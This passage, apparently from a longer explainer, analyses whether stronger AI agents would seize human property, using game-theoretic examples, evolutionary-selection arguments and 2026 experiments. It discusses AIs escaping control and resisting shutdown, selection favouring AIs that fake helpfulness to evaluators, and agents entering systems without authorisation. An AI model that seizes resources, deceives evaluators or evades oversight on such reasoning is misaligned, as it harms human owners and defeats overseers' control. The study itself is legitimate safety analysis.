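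Assadi worries most about the case of Tasmania, where he thinks European settlers may have gained by taking everything. The settlers were far more advanced than the Tasmanians and had never shared a property system with them. Assadi wants AIs to grow up inside human institutions so that humans and AIs do not meet as the Tasmanians and settlers did. He argues that if AIs have no rights, their common status gives them an obvious reason to unite against humans, as slaves have sometimes united against free people. If they own property and work in mixed organisations, they may form alliances that include humans.

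His proposal might weaken the motive for dividing the world into humans and AIs, but the two would still be easy to tell apart. Ownership records would identify the human owners even in companies that humans and AIs owned together. That would help a taker that spares only those who can fight back, like the discriminating intruder described earlier, because it does best against a group it can easily recognise.

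### Could every AI be next?

AIs might still fear that, once humans lost their property rights, some AIs would lose theirs too. Assadi asked Filan to imagine weak, medium and strong AIs. If the stronger ones robbed humans, the weak AIs would see that they were now the weakest. Filan answered that the strong could rob only those who did no work, so a weak AI would be safe as long as it was useful. Assadi replied that weak AIs will also become obsolete and will still own what they have saved. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so a rule that lets the strong rob the useless threatens anyone who expects to stop being useful.

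For this to work, AIs must differ in strength, and stronger models must keep arriving. Outdated AIs must also keep their savings and care what happens to them. If weak AIs could keep upgrading themselves, they would have less to fear from progress, and Filan guesses that AIs will be easier to upgrade than humans. If AIs were all about equally capable, a possibility Yudkowsky and Soares consider in *If Anyone Builds It*, no AI would be the obvious next victim after humans were robbed.

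Human behaviour is a rough test of the argument. People kill pigs, but by Assadi's logic they should worry about the example this sets, because far stronger AIs may one day decide how to treat people. Assadi told Filan that most people have never thought of this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about it, are not vegetarians either. One likely reason is that no single person's diet will change how AIs treat humanity.

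AIs would face the same difficulty. Suppose, in an example not taken from these writers, that 100 AIs each own property worth 100 and that humans own property worth 500 in total. One AI can take all the human property without risk. The theft makes property less secure, so every AI can now expect to lose 10. The AIs together lose 1,000, but the taker gains 500 and loses only 10. If it expects another AI to take the property anyway, it will lose the 10 either way, and holding back only means giving up the 500.

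AIs that acted as one would have good reason for restraint, because they would be giving up 500 to protect 10,000. Restraint would be worthwhile if it lowered their risk of losing everything by more than five percentage points. An AI acting alone would be giving up 500 to protect 100, so it would do better to take the human property even if restraint could make its own perfectly safe.

An AI that owned more than half of the economy might refrain from taking humans' property, because it could bear more than half of the resulting damage. But it would have the least reason to fear that its own property would be taken next. It would hold back only if that fear led other AIs to produce less, leaving less for it to buy from them.

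A good example must also influence the AIs that come later. The strongest AI would follow it only if it expected something stronger to come. If it knew it was the last, weaker AIs that foresaw this would gain nothing by setting it a good example. Filan raised the possibility that AI progress will eventually stop. Assadi thinks that is a long way off and that, even then, changing fashions or business methods could make old AIs obsolete. As long as no AI can be sure it is the last, AIs as a group have a reason to spare the weak, but a single AI that takes from them still gains unless others punish it.

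### What would make AIs punish a theft from humans?

Assadi suggested to Filan that AIs might police one another, because a theft from humans would undermine the whole property system. They would do so only under certain conditions:

- they can detect the theft and identify the taker;
- they expect thefts from humans to lead to thefts from AIs, and expect punishment to prevent this;
- each AI does better by taking part in the punishment than by standing aside;
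- together they can make the taker lose more than it gains.

The last condition is hard to meet when humans own a lot, because the expected punishment has to exceed the value of the stolen property (qP > V). In the illustration, the taker owned only 100 before the theft, so confiscating all of that would not offset a gain of 500. Even if the other AIs also returned the stolen property, their chance of catching the taker would have to be greater than five in six. Destroying the taker or excluding it from all future trade would be a stronger deterrent, if the other AIs had the power to do either.

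Getting AIs to take part raises the same problem that human villagers face. The other 99 AIs together lose 990 from the theft, but each loses only 10, so none would spend more than 10 to prevent it. As in a village, they might lose little by refusing to trade with the taker and with any AI that kept dealing with it. But such sanctions could just as well support a rule that only AIs can own property.

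The taker could also win support by sharing what it took. If all 100 AIs divided the human property equally, each would gain 5 and lose 10, so they would do better to leave it alone. But if a coalition of up to 49 divided the 500, each member would gain more than the 10 it lost. And if a theft from humans threatened AIs less, so that each expected to lose only 4, all 100 would gain by joining in. Much therefore depends on whether AIs would see a theft from humans as a threat to themselves.

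Some AIs might respond to a theft even if they had no wish to defend humans. Assadi told Filan that weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages once they feared for their own property, which he called a general strike. Filan imagined that the strongest AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the rest. He said the strongest could respond to a strike by killing the weaker AIs and running copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that the economy might still need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

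An AI that asks for higher pay because it fears theft is protecting itself, so it has a reason to ask even if other AIs don't. This avoids the problem of getting AIs to take part. But if it fears theft in general, it will ask every employer for more, and the taker will bear only part of the loss. To deter a taker, the weaker AIs would have to direct the strike at that taker, which brings back the problem of getting them to take part.

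Even rare thefts could start a chain reaction. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking from humans. If 100 AIs acted independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one would do so. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this could happen, and said the United States should have stopped the settlers moving onto Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the country would have had difficulty policing Jackson himself. AIs would have the same trouble if the strongest of them took from humans. The others could protect humans only if they could defeat it together or hurt it by refusing to work for it.

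## Would competition among AI agents favour those that take from humans?

If most AI agents leave human property alone but the few that take it grow richer and spread, takers may eventually become the majority without any agent changing its behaviour. Biologists reason this way about animals when they ask whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. To apply this reasoning to AI agents, we have to know what makes one kind of agent more common than another, and who controls those factors.

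### What could replace genes and offspring

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None requires DNA. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI agents will meet all three. He expects agents to differ because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, he argues, because developers modify existing models and reuse data and methods that worked. He expects some to spread faster because customers buy more of them and competitors imitate them.

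Earnings could translate into offspring more directly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year. An individual's offspring are the copies carried into the next cycle, which its revenue helps to pay for. By this measure, an agent that took human property and spent the proceeds on computing power would have more offspring than one that left it alone.

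Retraining can also select for taking from humans within a single model. If developers reward a model for profit and taking is profitable, the next version may take more readily, even if nobody wanted it to.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the options of the first and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected, so it will tend to do better. Other companies will copy it or lose business. As agents take over more decisions, including the design of their successors, humans lose the ability to correct them.

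Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, because they can then father more cubs of their own. Animals sometimes help relatives, or partners who can help them in return, but he doubts that such conditions will hold between humans and AIs that surpass them in every way.

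The same argument applies to property. An agent told never to take a human's property has fewer options than one told only to spare owners who can fight back, which is the discriminating strategy described earlier. By Hendrycks's reasoning, agents that follow this strategy should do better wherever human owners are weak and nobody else protects them.

Hendrycks does not calculate how large this advantage would be or how quickly such agents would spread. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asked for a formal model that included the people who choose which AIs to use.

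### Who does the selecting

Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions as fully as wolves do, but people decide which dogs breed, and they often kill dogs that attack humans. Many breeds are gentle as a result. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI development resembles dog breeding, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They accept that AI development may meet the conditions, but argue that one cannot predict from these conditions alone which traits will spread.

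Cowen had similarly argued that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, the opposite of selfish or dominant.

Boudry and Friederich do not think competition between companies has to change this. Airlines compete hard for customers, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the large settlements the airline had to pay for its security failures contributed to its bankruptcy.

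But airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. Customers likewise have a reason to favour AI agents that respect the customers' own property, but if an agent takes from strangers, its customer may profit and choose it again. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated AI need not be a safe one. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may select AIs for how well they kill. Protecting strangers requires penalising the people who select the agents when those agents steal, for example through liability or regulation.

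Boudry and Friederich think AIs could escape human control by copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision. They compare this to an animal that has "gone feral" by escaping its breeders and choosing its own mates. Like Hendrycks, they expect such competition to produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think AIs that can evolve might become dangerous long before they reach human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks we are further from that danger than they suggest.

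### A lasting advantage or a single gain

How quickly takers would spread depends on whether taking makes them grow faster every year or only makes them richer once. The following figures are an illustration, not taken from any of these writers. Suppose that AIs willing to take from humans own 1% of everything AIs hold, and that all AIs reinvest what they earn. If taking gives them a constant growth advantage of d per year, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by e^d each year. They own half of all AI holdings after t years, where e^(dt) = 99, so

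t = ln(99)/d ≈ 4.6/d.

This is 92 years if d is 5%, and about 9 years if d is 50%. Lo and Zhao similarly prove that, in their model, the expected time for the fastest-growing type to overtake another is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage.

If taking instead doubles the takers' holdings once, and those holdings then grow at the same rate as everyone else's, the takers' share rises from 1% to about 2% and stays there.

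An AI can seize most of what humans own, such as land, buildings and savings, only once. Human work produces new wealth every year, but taking a fixed amount of it each year adds less to the AI's growth rate as the AI gets richer. Taking 5 a year adds five percentage points to the annual growth of an AI that owns 100, but only half a point once it owns 1,000.

A single gain can still matter if it comes early. In the earlier illustration, 100 AIs each owned 100 and humans owned 500. An AI that took everything from humans would increase its share of AI holdings from 1% to 5.7%. If it had taken the same property when each AI owned only 1, it would have held 501 out of 600, or about 84%. Taking human property therefore increases an AI's share most when AIs own little, although they may then be too weak to take it.

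Early gains can also last. If large holdings earn better returns than small ones, or if the taker seizes land or energy that its rivals need to grow, it will keep pulling ahead after the theft. Otherwise, a single gain is fairly easy to cancel. If takers doubled their holdings, but other agents' reluctance to deal with them then cut their annual growth rate by one percentage point, their advantage would be gone after about 69 years. With a cut of ten percentage points, it would be gone after about seven.

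Hendrycks argues that an agent with looser limits has a lasting advantage, because it can profit whenever a new opportunity arises. An agent that took only from humans would run out of victims, while one that took from anyone unable to fight back could move on to weaker AIs. Selection may therefore favour generally unscrupulous agents much more strongly than agents that take only from humans, but the unscrupulous agents would take from humans too.

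The length of a generation also matters. If the takers' advantage is 1% per generation, they need about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That would take about 460 years with yearly generations, 38 years with monthly ones, and 15 months with daily ones. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, possibly only minutes long.

### Could humans make restraint the better strategy?

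Lo and Zhao model AIs that help humans at some sacrifice to themselves. Helping humans is different from leaving their property alone, but the two raise a similar problem. If humans do well, every AI that depends on them benefits, including those that never helped, so helpful AIs gain no advantage over their competitors merely because AIs need humans. Similarly, if an AI spared human property so that people would stay productive, AIs that took human property would share the benefit.

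Helpful AIs could still come out ahead if they depend on humans to restart them after a failure. Copies of a model share software and hardware, so a single failure can stop all of them at once, and humans may choose to restart the copies that have helped them. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of training cycles, and helping reduces a copy's offspring by 10% in the other cycles. If humans always recognise the helpful copies, and AIs cannot restart without human help, selection favours models in which one copy in five helps. A model needs some helpful copies to survive a failure, but having more of them slows its growth in normal times.

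This protection weakens as AIs become less dependent on humans. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection in this example favours no help at all once the AIs' own capacity to restart copies reaches about a fifth of what humans provide. AIs could therefore lose their reason to help long before they could manage without people.

Humans could also limit the copying of AIs that behave badly, but Lo and Zhao find that heavier penalties are not always better. In one example, helping humans reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. AIs that really help do best only if the penalty for being judged unhelpful is a reduction in copies of between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is 10%, AIs that ignore humans do best, and if it is 90%, those that fake helpfulness do best, because honest AIs lose so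 much when evaluators misjudge them.

Once the penalties end, helpful behaviour can decline quickly. If helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, humans do not favour the AIs that help them, and failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to self-serving ones falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. If deceiving human evaluators earns an AI extra computing power, selection favours AIs that are both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests that humans could reduce this risk by allocating computing power based on performance on a well-defined task instead of their own judgement.

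That might prevent AIs from charming their evaluators, but whether it protected owners would depend on the task. If the task were to earn as much money as possible, an agent could do well by stealing unless somebody detected the theft and deducted the proceeds.

### Where the biological model may not fit

Developers make large changes to AI systems on purpose, whereas genetic mutations are random and mostly small. A developer that finds its agents taking from people can retrain all of them, which no breeder can do with living animals. But a careless update can spread this behaviour just as quickly.

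Companies also copy each other's methods. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development less like natural selection, because traits no longer pass only from parent to offspring. But copying does not necessarily make human owners safer. If an agent profits by taking from humans and rival companies copy what made it profitable, taking can spread much faster than it would if that agent had to outgrow all the others.

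There may also be very few kinds of agent. If five models have equal holdings and one begins to take from humans, takers start with 20% of all holdings instead of 1%. With a growth advantage of 5% a year, they would reach half in about 28 years rather than 92. Chance also matters more with only five models, since a single lawsuit or technical failure could remove one that would otherwise have spread.

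An evolutionarily stable strategy only has to withstand rare deviants, but one update can change every copy of an AI model at once. In the simple hawk-dove game, Bourgeois would disappear if more than half the population switched to anti-bourgeois together. A stable convention could therefore collapse if one developer supplied most of the agents. If the copies began taking from humans together, there might also be too many of them for other AIs to punish.

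Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which all copies of a model act alike. Selection then favours either a model whose copies all help humans or one whose copies never do. In the example where one copy in five helped, selection would favour no help at all once the AIs' own capacity to restart copies exceeded about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of a fifth. A model whose copies all act alike cannot protect itself against failures by having only some of them help.

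AI agents may also foresee the effects of selection and act to change them. Boudry and Friederich ask why AIs far more intelligent than humans would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own development. AIs that feared for their own property could try to stop takers from multiplying, and would have time to act if takers grew only slightly faster than everyone else.

However, AIs with foresight could end the competition over human property just as surely by agreeing to divide it among themselves as by agreeing to leave it alone. Harris's model cannot be used to determine which is more likely because it does not include communication between AIs.

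### Experiments with AI agents

An experimenter could test the evolutionary argument by giving a resource to one AI agent, letting a stronger agent take it, and then copying the agents in proportion to what they ended up with. No such experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, whether with language models or with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. No experiment from those years seems to have tested even the simpler question of whether a stronger AI agent respects a weaker one's ownership in a hawk-dove or territory game.

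*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a game in which two reinforcement-learning agents compete for 100 tiles over 250 steps, and the one that owns the most at the end wins. The game places the agents symmetrically, and each won about half of 1,000 games when both moved at random. Since neither agent is stronger and the aim is to own as many tiles as possible, the game doesn't show whether an agent would spare a weak owner.

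The closest experiment on unequal power is *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), in which four language-model agents draw on a shared pool of resources. When all four had equal power, they divided the payoffs almost equally, scoring between 0.978 and 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. In three other versions, one agent was dominant, and average equality fell by 4.1%, 10.2% and 20.5%.

Results varied widely between models. In the version with the largest fall, a dominant agent running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of the remaining pool, and one on Llama-3.3-70B took 87.4%. The reasoning model o3 took only 20.5%, and equality fell by just 4.2%. Some models held back even when they had the power to take much more. But the pool was common property, so they showed restraint in sharing, not respect for what a weaker agent already owned.

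The differences between models provide the variation that selection needs, but they do not show which models would spread, because the experiment did not copy agents according to how much they took, and customers choose models for many other reasons. In 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, including those of the AI company Hugging Face in a case that Lo and Zhao mention. Selection would favour these agents only if they went on to earn more or leave more copies than agents that stay within their limits, which such incidents do not show.
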